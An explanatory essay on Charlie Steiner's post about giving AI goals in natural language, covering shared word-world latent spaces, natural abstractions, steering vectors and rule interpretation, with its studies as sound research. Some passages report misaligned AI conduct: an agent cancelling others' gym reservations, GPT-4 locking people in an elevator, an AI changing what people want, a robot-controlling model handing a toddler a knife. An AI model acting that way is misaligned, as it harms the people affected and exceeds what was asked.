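# Charlie Steiner's "What's the dream for giving natural language commands to AI?"

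## The question Steiner asked and the ideas behind it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. One of its older projects is value learning, which aims to have an AI learn what humans want because human wants are too numerous and complicated to list by hand. Ordinary language seems to offer a way around this difficulty. People already tell each other what they want in English, mostly successfully, so an AI that understands English well enough might take instructions the same way.

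In October 2019 Charlie Steiner, an independent writer on value learning with a PhD in condensed matter physics, took up that idea in a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for this kind of research. He describes a scheme for learning values from language, then explains its appeal and why it would probably fail. He does not propose that anyone build it.

### The genie picture

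Steiner begins with people who think of an AI as a genie. They think the goal of AI research is to be able to tell the machine what to do, perhaps in plain English. They expect a smart machine to understand what its owner means and to do it, because doing anything else would be stupid.

He calls this naive because making an AI do what we want is nothing like instructing a human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had argued the point at length in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), using stories from programming tutors. Some students put comments like "Now I need you to put these letters on the screen" in their Pascal programs because they thought the computer wouldn't otherwise know what they wanted. Another student, assigned a program to calculate a cookie recipe, began it with an instruction to preheat the oven. A human reader would fill in what these students left out, but a computer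 can't do so unless somebody has built that ability into it. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of AI, which has no ghost inside it to look over the instructions and decide how to follow them. Typing "Make whatever chess moves you think are best" into a very fast processor won't make it play chess. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did play better than its programmers, but every good move it made resulted from the code they had written.

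Yudkowsky had hand-written programs in mind, and training on large quantities of text has since produced systems that respond quite sensibly to requests like the one about chess. But a system's interpretation of a request, however good, still results from how people built the system, and so does whatever it does with that interpretation. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a later LessWrong essay, treats this as a crux in disagreements about AI risk. Skeptics find it absurd that a machine smarter than humans in all respects could fail to see why people asked it to fix climate change. The essay answers that actions follow from goals, and a machine may know perfectly well what someone meant without having the goal of doing it. The title includes "partial" because the skeptics' intuition may also point to a promising approach that alignment researchers have overlooked.

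Steiner similarly concedes that if an AI really understood what we meant, we might be able to just tell it what to do. But getting an AI to understand what we mean is more or less the whole problem, because meaning is not a physical property like the charge of the electron and is, he writes, "nowhere in the words themselves."

In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan mention an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The agent satisfied the literal wording of a request like "Book me into the gym class," which requires only that the speaker's name be on the list. A human assistant would have reported that the class was full, knowing that the request covers only free places even though nobody thinks to say so. Schneier and Raghavan describe the problem as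 a gap between "wishes as stated and wishes as intended," and they propose measuring it with a "genie coefficient," which is how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. They doubt that better wording could ever close the gap, since nobody has ever been able to specify human intentions in full.

If the words leave out part of the message, the hearer has to supply it. A few months after the post-mortem, Steiner (2020) used an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice to explain how this works, in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*. (Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, including how one wants to be modeled.) In one example, a driver flashes his headlights at another driver to get her to check hers. The flash itself doesn't refer to her headlights, and she has no reflex that makes her check them. The signal works because he expects her to ask herself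 why anyone would do such an odd thing, and to conclude that he has noticed something wrong with her lights. He has a model of her, which contains a model of him, and so on for a few layers. Steiner adds that someone who could reason only at the bottom layer would have to treat other people as stimulus-response machines, more or less black boxes with complicated behavior.

A hearer needs even more to understand moral language. To make sense of "treat your sister fairly," a person draws on a sense of what is fair, and the speaker relies on the two of them having roughly the same one. Steiner says that when you understand moral language, you are implicitly using your morals. He wanted to test whether an AI trained until it functionally understood moral language would implicitly be using your morals too. If so, the naive picture would be partly right.

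### The artificial intentional stance

Preferences are as hard to locate as meanings. Steiner thinks of himself as having preferences, but he is made of atoms, and his preferences are nowhere in the atoms. They are an abstraction that he and other people use when they think about him. To learn his preferences, an AI has to use the same abstraction, or a very similar one. In an earlier post from 2019, he used the term "artificial intentional stance" for this missing ability to model humans, and the things they care about, the way humans do.

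The phrase comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. A chemist who works out how a material will behave from its composition and the laws of physics is taking the physical stance. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. They are taking the design stance, which assumes that the clock will do what its makers designed it to do. With people, we nearly always take the intentional stance. We treat the person as a rational agent, work out what they ought to believe given their place in the world and what they ought to want, and predict that they will act on those beliefs to get what they want. Dennett thinks this works on people almost all the time, and that we do it so habitually that we overlook it.

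Dennett imagines a contest to show how much we can predict by treating people as having beliefs and desires. Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone, and a human eavesdropper learns from her side of the conversation that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and that he should pick up some wine. The eavesdropper predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knows all of physics makes the same prediction by tracking particles, but has to calculate, among many other things, how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away. A Martian who used only physics would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them. We can see what those movements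 have in common only by describing the broker as wanting the shares.

Dennett used the Martian to argue that beliefs and desires are objective patterns, which exist whether or not anybody cares to see them. The Martian is also a fair illustration of Steiner's worry about AI. Steiner calls the concepts an AI uses in its own best predictive model of the world its native ontology. Training for accuracy improves that model, but the model can in principle become extremely accurate about humans without containing anything that corresponds to "wants." So a programmer cannot get the artificial intentional stance simply by rewarding correct predictions, because the stance is supposed to be different from the model that predicts best.

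Unlike the Martians, real machines have limited computing power, as people do, so if people think in terms of desires because it is efficient, an AI might come to do so too. Steiner doubts this. He argues that efficiency does not determine a single model, and that the psychological models people use to understand each other have changed over history, so an AI's model could differ from ours by at least that much. Dennett also grants that two schemes for interpreting a person may come out about equally good, but he considers radically different interpretations "practically negligible" in the case of human beings. If he is right, a machine that predicted people efficiently would be unlikely to use a very different model from ours. That still might not be close enough, because two models of a person could agree about nearly everything in that person's present life and disagree about situations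 that nobody has been in yet, and a powerful AI could bring such situations about. Steiner asks whether you would let an AI with such a model of you build surroundings unlike any you have known because it predicted that you would love them.

Steiner also argues that it isn't enough to let the AI model the world however it likes and then add a rule that one special object, the human, is an agent with desires. Suppose that human wants to eat a strawberry. The AI would represent the human as wanting something, but it would still represent the strawberry in its native ontology, perhaps as a mass of biochemistry, which isn't how people think of the thing they want. When people think about someone wanting a strawberry, they think of the fruit in terms of how a person might get or eat it, and they think of eating in terms of human desires and abilities. Steiner compares this with what the psychologist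 James J. Gibson called affordances, the actions that a thing offers to someone. For example, a door can be opened or locked, but an experienced thief may see ways of getting past it that other people do not.

Steiner returned to the point in *The AI is the model*, which he posted four days before the post-mortem. In that post, the AI has to look at a lot of atoms and see "Charlie wants to go to the gym." It needs human-style abstractions for "go" and "gym" as well as for Charlie, because no specific state of the native ontology is the thing Charlie wants. Steiner's phrase for this is "abstraction is contagious." Biologists call the world as a particular organism models it the organism's umwelt. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb on and mammals, which it detects by smell and warmth. To help Charlie, an AI needs a model of his umwelt, which includes the gym.

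This changed what Steiner thought value learning should produce. He had first hoped to extract a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and plug it into a separate planning system. But human concepts often involve duration and change, so the function would have to score whole histories of the world, which would make it too large to construct or use. The planner would instead have to keep going back to the abstract model of humans, and soon the AI's values could not be cleanly separated from the rest of the system.

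Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a well-known formal approach, runs into related trouble. In CIRL, a machine assumes that an agent is producing the behavior it observes, infers that agent's goal, and then acts to help. Steiner objects that the entire universe determines the machine's inputs, and a machine that can model only part of the universe has no guarantee that the part it settles on will correspond to a human. The machine has to pick humans out as possible teammates before it can cooperate with them.

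Steiner concludes that the artificial intentional stance will need information from humans, about humans, however it is trained. It also has to connect to the rest of the AI, since a model of what people want is useless unless it affects planning. Language is an obvious source of the information. People who talk about Charlie and the gym have already chosen a level of detail at which to describe them, and Steiner describes the dream as learning the stance from what that choice implies. He is unsure whether the levels built into language are the right ones: "I don't know, it might be?" Dennett points out that speech often forces people to state a desire more exactly than they have it, as when a diner asks for some baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" A machine that took sentences as exact records of what people want would therefore learn some precision that their desires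 never had.

### Alien concepts and the cat camera

Steiner found it useful to consider using language to address one particular failure, the problem of alien concepts. An alien concept is a learned concept that fits the training examples but extends to new cases in a way people would reject. He gives the example of an image classifier that learns to recognize dogs by the texture of their fur. It may do very well on ordinary photographs, but it fails when shown a dog without fur, or fur without a dog. Steiner then asks the reader to replace the dogs with human values, and the fur with any "superficial features that work well on the training set."

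More checking against the same sort of examples will not reveal the fault, because the concept gets those examples right. New conditions reveal it, and an AI that acts on the world creates new conditions as it goes. This follows a general pattern called Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks what we want under ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it when something strongly optimizes the measure. Sorting photographs involves little optimization of the fur concept, but a machine trying to fill the world with as much "dog" as possible would probably discover that fur is easier to produce than dogs. Steiner's own scheme has this problem once the AI starts choosing actions.

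Getting a machine to obey *some* words is easy. Suppose a video camera is connected to an image captioner, which is a program that describes pictures in words, and the captioner is connected to a reinforcement learner, which is a program that learns by trial and error to raise a score. If the goal is set to "cat," the camera will look for cats, so the device does take goals in natural language. Steiner leaves its defects as an exercise for the reader, but one is presumably that a poster of a cat would count as a cat. He observes that it is a lot harder to get the camera to look for what's best in life. Anyone can collect photographs of cats and check the captions, but there is no agreed set of examples of "what's best in life," and if the captioner latched on to smiling faces or sunsets, nothing in its score would show the mistake.

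Steiner thinks that we put too much magic into the word "understand." He is willing to say that an AI understands people if it can hold a good conversation and extract real-world information from what they tell it. But he doesn't think it follows that giving the AI goals must be a lot like giving goals to a person, because a system can do both without taking the intentional stance toward humans. Dennett might have disagreed, since he held that anyone who wants to learn what other intelligent beings know has to see them as having beliefs and desires, so genuine communication involves taking that stance. Perhaps the disagreement is only about how much a decent conversation requires, since a program could hold one by producing plausible replies. Steiner suggests taking an AI that models language well and working through, step by step, how one would get it to choose actions that are good for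 humans. He says that this exercise makes the problems clear.

At the end of the earlier post, Steiner said he would try to look at whether one could solve AI safety by prompting GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2019, with "Q: What does the human want? A:". GPT-2 continued a text with likely next words, so it would have given the kind of answer that tends to follow such a question in its training text. That answer might have been wise, but it would not have been about any particular human. GPT-2 also had no model of the surrounding world in which to find that human, and no procedure for turning the answer into actions. The scheme that Steiner analyzed in October was meant to supply what was missing, starting with a single internal representation for both language and the world.

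## One internal model for words and the world

Steiner's scheme starts with a latent space, the space of vectors (lists of numbers) that a trained model uses internally to represent its inputs. He wanted to "squish the world and natural language into the same latent space," so that the AI would end up with nearly the same vector whether it watched Charlie walk into the gym or read that Charlie is at the gym.

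### Four functions

In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes asked what the inputs and outputs would be. Steiner replied with the four functions below, though without the names U, P, R and W. O stands for an observation such as a camera frame, T for a piece of text, S for the state of the AI's world model, and the subscript for the time.

- U (update): (Oₜ, Sₜ) → Sₜ₊₁
- P (predict): (Oₜ, Sₜ) → Oₜ₊₁
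- R (read): T → S
- W (write): S → T

The encoders U and R turn inputs into states, and the decoders P and W turn states back into observations or text. All four share S, so they can be chained. For example, W(U(Oₜ, Sₜ)) gives Tₜ₊₁, an English description of what the AI has been observing.

Suppose the AI has a camera pointed at the door of a gym. Charlie walks in, and U changes the state to one in which he is inside. A minute later the camera shows only a closed door. A program that attached words directly to camera frames would print "a closed door." But the state still has Charlie behind the door, so W can produce "Charlie is at the gym," and U and P, applied repeatedly, predict that he will eventually come out. R can also turn the sentence "Charlie is at the gym" into a state with Charlie in the gym, which P can use to predict what the camera will show. The sentence leaves out his clothes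 and the machine he is using, so R needs some way to leave such details open. Steiner did want the model to have some properties of a hierarchical probabilistic model, although he mostly pictured a big recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

The closed door example shows one reason he wanted words to attach to states of the world model rather than to raw sensor data. His second reason was that an AI whose preferences were only about its sensory inputs could satisfy them with a convincing picture, as the cat camera could with a poster.

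Steiner wanted the model's two halves, one for text and one for the world, to share associations between words and observations, but not dynamics. After "Charlie is at the gym," a text might continue "He hates it there," while in the world, what comes next might be Charlie lifting a weight. Byrnes wondered why Steiner called this two linked models, since a brain seems to have one world model connected to speech, vision and action. Steiner admitted he went back and forth on it. Different tasks would use different but overlapping subsets of the parts.

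### Training, with and without pairs

Prediction trains U and P by having the AI guess the next camera frame and adjust when it is wrong. Reconstruction trains R and W by having the AI encode a sentence as a state and try to recover the sentence from that state. Translation trains both pairs together, using examples in which somebody has matched a sentence to a history of observations.

Steiner intended the language half to encourage "greedy reification," his term for actively trying to form a concept for each word. To produce "gym" at the right times, W needs something in S that differs between gyms and other places, so the training rewards the AI for having such a concept. The hope is that this also works for "human values." But the concept only has to correlate with the word, so a concept of a gym as any room with a treadmill would earn most of the reward. This is the problem of alien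 concepts again. Some words also don't refer to anything, such as "sake" in "Charlie exercises for his health's sake," so a world model gains nothing from having a concept for them.

Joint training should also let the AI's understanding of our wishes improve along with its understanding of the world, because R leads into S and a more capable AI would have a better S. Nobody would have to rewrite the wishes for each smarter AI. But this depends on the improved model keeping concepts that the words can attach to, and Steiner had argued that better prediction doesn't guarantee human concepts.

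Labeled pairs are expensive, while unlabeled video and text are plentiful. Steiner expected that training each half on its own data would reduce the number of pairs needed. A little algebra shows what this training can't do alone. Let Q be any rotation of the latent space, and replace R with "R, then Q" and W with "Q⁻¹, then W." Reconstruction works exactly as well as before, because

W(Q⁻¹(Q(R(T)))) = W(R(T)).

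But "Charlie is at the gym" may now map to the state in which Charlie is asleep at home. A few labeled pairs could determine Q. So could the structure of the two halves, if sentences about gyms, beds and offices are arranged relative to each other much as the places are, and only one rotation lines up the two arrangements. Steiner thought unpaired training would help to the extent that language and the world share important patterns. He kept some pairs because they identify the correspondence people mean much more efficiently, and because unpaired training might find a different one.

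### Parsing the command instead

One commenter thought Steiner was overlooking an existing field, computational semantics. On this view the AI should parse a command into Davidsonian event semantics, a logical notation that goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, and interpret the result using its knowledge base. The lecture slides *Event semantics* give the flavor. "Mary drank coffee in the garden" becomes a claim that there is an event which is a drinking, has Mary as its subject and coffee as its object, and is located in the garden. States work the same way, so Charlie's sentence might become

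∃s : Subj(s, Charlie) ∧ loc(s, gym).

With this notation, a machine can infer by rule that Mary's formula remains true when the garden is deleted, and a person can check the inference. But "gym" is still just a symbol that the knowledge base has to connect to gyms, and Steiner was trying to get a machine to learn that connection. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a later essay from the same community, treats what statements resolve to inside a world model as the central problem of semantics. *The problem of finding a good representation of abstract thoughts* objects even to the logic, arguing that people in semantics often make sentences look formal without making them suitable for inference or specifying the background knowledge that inference needs.

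Researchers had tried for decades to write that knowledge down. Steedman (2017), a computational linguist who wanted a semantics that would support logic, listed many hand-built resources, called them extremely useful but "notoriously incomplete and language-specific," and turned to machine learning to fill the gaps. Learned representations have since prevailed for open-ended commands, but formal notation has returned as something a learned model produces for itself. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. So the commenter may get some of the checkable reasoning, at least in games whose rules are clean enough to write down.

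### What pictures and captions have in common

OpenAI's CLIP (2021), the first famous shared space for words and images, relied entirely on pairs. OpenAI trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images from the web, pulling each image toward its own caption and away from other captions. CLIP was useful for search and classification, but it attached words to pictures, so it would have described Charlie's gym as a closed door.

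Huh and colleagues (2024) then proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as neural networks grow and train on more data, the networks' representations converge on a common model of reality, whether the data are images or text. This would help Steiner's scheme a great deal, because its two halves would develop the same representations without anyone matching them. For evidence, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, found the ten nearest neighbors of each image in a vision model and of each caption in a language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The lists from more capable language models overlapped more with those from vision models.

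Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this evidence was weaker than it seemed. In a collection of 1,024 items, two models can agree on an item's neighbors because there is nothing closer to choose. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while models of the same kind still agreed with each other. With more to choose from, a vision model may match a car to others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to others about the same make of car. The overlap held steady only when the neighborhoods grew with the collection, which means the models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. The researchers compare the models to organisms whose umwelten, or perceived worlds, overlap.

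*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) defends part of the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues had found that the trend toward agreement leveled off in newer language models, but Herbst and colleagues recovered it by using careful, detailed captions. With these captions, the correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.26 and 0.46 on two sets of short, noisier captions. Agreement between vision and language still reached only a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. They tested collections of about a thousand items, so their result doesn't answer the objection about fine detail. They also found no significant relationship between agreement with vision and skill at mathematical word problems, perhaps because such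 reasoning has less to do with what is visible.

### Finding the rotation without pairs

A partial match in shape might still be enough to find Q. The closest thing to Steiner's stitched encoders and decoders is vec2vec, which Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. It translates between embeddings, the vectors that different models assign to whole texts. Each model has one adapter that maps its embeddings into a shared latent space and another that maps them back out. Jha and colleagues trained the system without ever giving it two vectors for the same text. They trained it to reconstruct each vector, to recover each vector after translating it into the other model's space and back (cycle consistency), and to preserve the distances between vectors. They also trained discriminators, networks that classify vectors as translated or real,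 and rewarded the translator when its output was classified as real.

It worked well, with cosine similarities of up to 0.96 between a translation and the correct vector (1 means that two vectors point the same way). But training was so unstable that Jha and colleagues had to pick the best of several runs, and some translations failed on unfamiliar material. One translator trained on questions and Wikipedia answers found the right match among 8,192 candidates 84% of the time on similar text but only 1% of the time on medical records, although the average cosine similarity hardly changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. Translations can therefore be close to the correct vectors on average and still match nearly every text to the wrong one. Vec2vec also had text on both sides, which makes its problem easier than Steiner's.

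*It's a (Blind) Match!* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) was the first feasibility study of matching vision to language blind, and built an image classifier that beat chance without any image-text labels. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) extended this to large sets of individual images and captions. Its method, GeoWarP, sorts the images and the captions into 30 clusters each, then matches image clusters to caption clusters so that the similarities within one set agree as closely as possible with those within the other. From this rough start, it alternates between using the current rotation to pair each image with a caption and computing the best rotation for those pairs.

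Schnaus and colleagues measured the fraction of captions that are closer to an image than its true caption is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. GeoWarP averaged 0.154, which means that out of 1,000 captions, about 150 wrong ones would rank ahead of the right one. CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, scored 0.0006. GeoWarP usually got the type of scene and the broad kind of object right but missed the details.

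Its results with a few labeled pairs support Steiner's expectation more directly. In a test with one vision model, one language model and up to 20 pairs, Schnaus and colleagues got errors 14 to 28 times lower than the best rival method's. The rival methods that matched the result GeoWarP got without any pairs needed 100 to 500 pairs.

The blind search often fails, however. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried it five times on each of 21 combinations of vision and text encoders, and it failed in 68 of 105 attempts. They then pooled seven vision encoders run on the same images and three text encoders run on the same texts, and searched for a single rotation between the pools. Failures fell to zero, and the average error fell from 0.1457 to 0.0099. Pooling probably helps because the quirks of individual encoders partly cancel out, leaving two shapes that are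 more alike. But when Yin and colleagues used the result to name what was in a picture, average accuracy across ten datasets was only 19.6%, up from 10.9%. Aircraft models and traffic signs remained hard to identify even with a rotation fitted with pairs.

The vision-language tests of GeoWarP and the pooled search mostly used captions people wrote to describe pictures. Schnaus and colleagues point out that much web text doesn't describe a visual scene, and that unpaired data alone can't yet reliably show whether two spaces are similar enough to match. Yin and colleagues partly address this by checking a rotation against others fitted separately on different encoders, which detected failures on their captioned photographs. Agreement among encoders is still weaker evidence than a correct label, because they could all share a mistake.

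### From captions to a robot's kitchen

Static pictures also leave out U, the function that keeps the world state up to date. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (2023) describes Dynalang, an agent that comes closer to the full design. It learns one predictive model of language and vision and uses it to plan and act. But it learns how to act from task rewards, while Steiner wanted a sentence to supply the goal. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti built something like W, a program that translates an agent's latent plans into English descriptions of what the agent expects to happen.

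Today's leading models instead learn mostly by predicting text, with paired data connecting images to it, and they act by writing more text or code. They have no separate function that maintains a world state, so they have to infer where Charlie is from the text and images available to them. The same process predicts how a text continues and how events continue, so the two share dynamics, which Steiner wanted to avoid.

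This design works better in a physical setting than one might expect. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with a head camera and two three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, then faced ten new scenes per task with only the notes and code it had written during practice. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, including every episode of playing a given melody on a toy piano and of adding on an abacus. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. The models presumably understood the word "dishwasher", but they lacked enough control, or a good enough running estimate of where the dish, the rack and the hand were.

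A model that means well can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood their environment, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rates are little guide to ordinary use. But the results suggest a model can understand an instruction and still connect it to the wrong state of the world.

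For a dish or a gym, people can find such errors by looking at the rack or walking through the door. The caption experiments depend on the same kind of check, since each photograph has a true caption and the error score is the fraction of captions that the method places closer to the photograph than the true one. No comparable set of scenes has the true caption "human values satisfied." Getting the broad category right is also less useful here. A method that confuses two models of aircraft has still found the aircraft, but two ideas of a good future may both belong to the category "people doing well" and differ in the details that people care about, such as whether anyone chose the life they are living.

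## What a phrase such as "human values" refers to

In Steiner's scheme, the function R, which turns text into a state of the world model, also turns a wish into a goal. A programmer types "human values satisfied," R encodes the phrase as a vector v, and the AI treats v as the direction in which states of the world get better. This direction is the target vector. Steiner didn't specify how to score a state against it, but the simplest way would be to take the state s that the AI predicts from a plan and compute

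score(s) = s · v,

which is high when s lies far along the direction of v. If the wish is "Charlie is at the gym," states with Charlie in the gym should score high, and anyone can check whether they do. R would also return a vector for "human values satisfied," but it returns a vector for any sentence whatsoever, including ones that don't refer to anything.

### Wording the wish

One commenter on the 2019 post guessed that the AI would get a reward when it saw the text "you did what we wanted." Steiner thought this wording was too simple, because an AI could satisfy it by changing what people want. If Charlie wants to be fit, for example, it may be easier to talk him out of it than to get him to the gym. Steiner preferred to mention "human values" in the abstract, or maybe "human values as of 2020." The date sets the standard as the values people held that year, so the AI gains nothing by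 changing people's values later. He also doubted that adding some specifics, such as friendship, learning and interesting lives, would do much harm.

With the date fixed at 2020, the phrase "human values" is still partly ambiguous. Many people in 2020 hoped to become wiser or kinder, and an AI that preserved their values but ignored that hope would leave out some of what they valued.

Steiner didn't expect anyone to find the perfect wording. He mainly hoped that the latent space would contain enough common sense that "small perturbations of the vector won't screw up the future." "Human values satisfied" and "a fulfilling life for everyone" would give somewhat different vectors, but a world of friendships and absorbing work should rank above a world of sedated people under both. While writing this, he noticed that this hope should imply testable statistical properties. The harm from a small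 error also depends on how the AI chooses its actions. But the hope assumes that the phrase already maps to a vector near the right concept.

### One phrase, many concepts

John Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, distinguishes learning human values from pointing to them. A simulation of every molecule in some humans would predict their behavior as well as Dennett's Martian does, so in a sense it would contain their values. But nobody could use those values as a goal without specifying which pattern in the molecules they are. The same is true of the trees in a simulated forest. Yet neural networks trained to predict things often develop something simple that responds to trees, such as one neuron or one direction in latent space.

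Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps only the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in an oak makes no difference to somebody across the field, because noise in the air between them wipes out that information. Any system with limited capacity benefits from such summaries, so people and machines should tend to arrive at the same ones.

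Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values. Someone would then have to get a second round of training to use that representation. Data about what people want is always imperfect, and a capable learner might model the process that produced the data, such as the raters' habits. Wentworth hoped the data could be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy for the learner to figure out that process. Using the concept of values it already had would then be the easiest way to score well. He gave this step a 10 to 20% chance of working, and the whole path about 10%.

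In the discussion, he added a distinction that he said nearly everyone he had talked to had missed. He was confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about values themselves, which vary across cultures far more than ideas of what counts as a tree. His doubt about values makes the 70% seem high. *Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and argues that a system's abstractions depend on its senses as well as on the world, so a creature with much blurrier senses than ours would lack many concepts that seem natural to us.

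A model trained on text gets its concept of values from what people write. One reviewer of Wentworth's post thought that in this case we wouldn't need natural abstractions, since we could "just utter the words" and see which neurons respond. R does something close to this. The reviewer didn't expect to like the result, because "human values" as people use the term in the average YouTube video is a contradictory mess with a lot of showing off. The phrase might instead mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, but the reviewer doubted that anyone could recognize that concept even from ten examples.

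Steiner argued in his *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* (2022), a series of short daily posts, that the number of candidates is a problem for the plan. People talk about each other in many ways, each with its own building blocks, and more than one of these building blocks is called "human values." If none of them is natural, the plan fails for lack of a shared concept. But if one is natural, then probably nearly all of them are, and there may even be a continuum. The structure of the world then provides most, but not almost all, of what is needed to pick out the target, so people have to be careful about the examples they give and how they judge the results.

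*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that abstractions are natural to different degrees, and that an AI will mostly use the most natural one. The essay defines "ideal values" as the values we would be happy for a powerful system to optimize if we were fully informed. It tentatively suggests that the most natural abstraction is a minimal model of what different models of those values have in common. A commenter asked what one could do with such a model, and was told that optimizing it would be existentially safe. The essay gives no argument for this. The minimal model might well include people staying alive and out of pain, but it would leave out whatever the different models disagree about, and a system optimizing it would have no reason to protect those things.

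Another worry is that a few words can't carry enough information to specify something as complicated as human values. Jacy Reese Anthis answers it in *Natural language alignment*, which proposes giving a capable language model a collection of alignment research and telling it to be aligned in the sense the researchers are trying to get at. Anthis thinks of the command as a seed, with the rest of the information coming from the model's training text and its own reasoning. The command only has to select a concept that the model already has, and selecting one of a thousand concepts takes only about ten bits. Anthis's answer therefore seems right about the quantity of information, but it doesn't show that the words select the concept we meant, which was Steiner's difficulty.

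### Concept vectors and prompts

Researchers have since tested how well a single direction in latent space captures a concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on 500 concepts in two small open language models. One simple method averages the model's internal vectors h over text that contains the concept, such as text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and subtracts the average over text that doesn't:

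w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).

One can use w to recognize the concept in new text, by computing h · w, or to steer the model, by adding a multiple of w to its internal vectors while it writes. In the table, recognition is the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is high only if the output includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

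| Method | Recognition | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (a vector trained to classify) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe recognizes concepts as well as any method here but is almost useless for producing them. Steiner's AI would use its target vector to score states, which is more like recognition, so the results in the first column are mildly encouraging. But those results come from ordinary passages, and a planner would search for states that score higher than any ordinary state.

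Vectors have improved since. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal vectors into many candidate concepts, had scored only 0.165 for steering on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labeled those concepts more carefully and got them to steer about as well as a light form of fine-tuning, though still not as well as prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that imitates the internal changes a prompt causes. It beat prompting on two parts of AxBench, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) did worse than prompting on AxBench but better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

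None of these results is about a concept as broad as "human values." *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that AxBench's concepts are often fine-grained, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that the benchmark measures side effects only on fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen also consider the comparison a bit unfair, since developers train these models to respond to prompts. I don't think that helps the case for a fixed target vector much, though. A prompt probably works well because the model can reinterpret the words for each task, while a fixed vector pushes the same way every time.

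Developers now mostly state their wishes in words, in long documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The model's interpretation of those words then takes the place of Steiner's target vector.

### Readers of the same rule

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The model was told that a deadly virus was outside and a strict lockdown was in force. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, it shut the doors and locked them in. The First Law's wording permits this reading, though few people would want it.

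He and colleagues took 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution and had five language models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with them, to measure how often readings differ. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. That share was over 85% for two of them, including the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit." Some of the disagreement is probably about whether a rule applies, since it is hard to say whether a spreadsheet formula indicates a desire for humanity's benefit. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often the models disagree about something important.

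He and colleagues then had a model reword five rules to reduce disagreement among twelve ways of interpreting them. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve give the same verdict. Changing a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty into one to "not promote or condone" them cut the average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. Most human annotators saw no substantial shift in meaning, but a reply about spreadsheets easily satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. This casts some doubt on Steiner's hope about small perturbations, because two wordings that seemed nearly equivalent to people led to different verdicts on ordinary conversations. He and colleagues also warn that a rule everyone reads the same way may still not match what its author intended.

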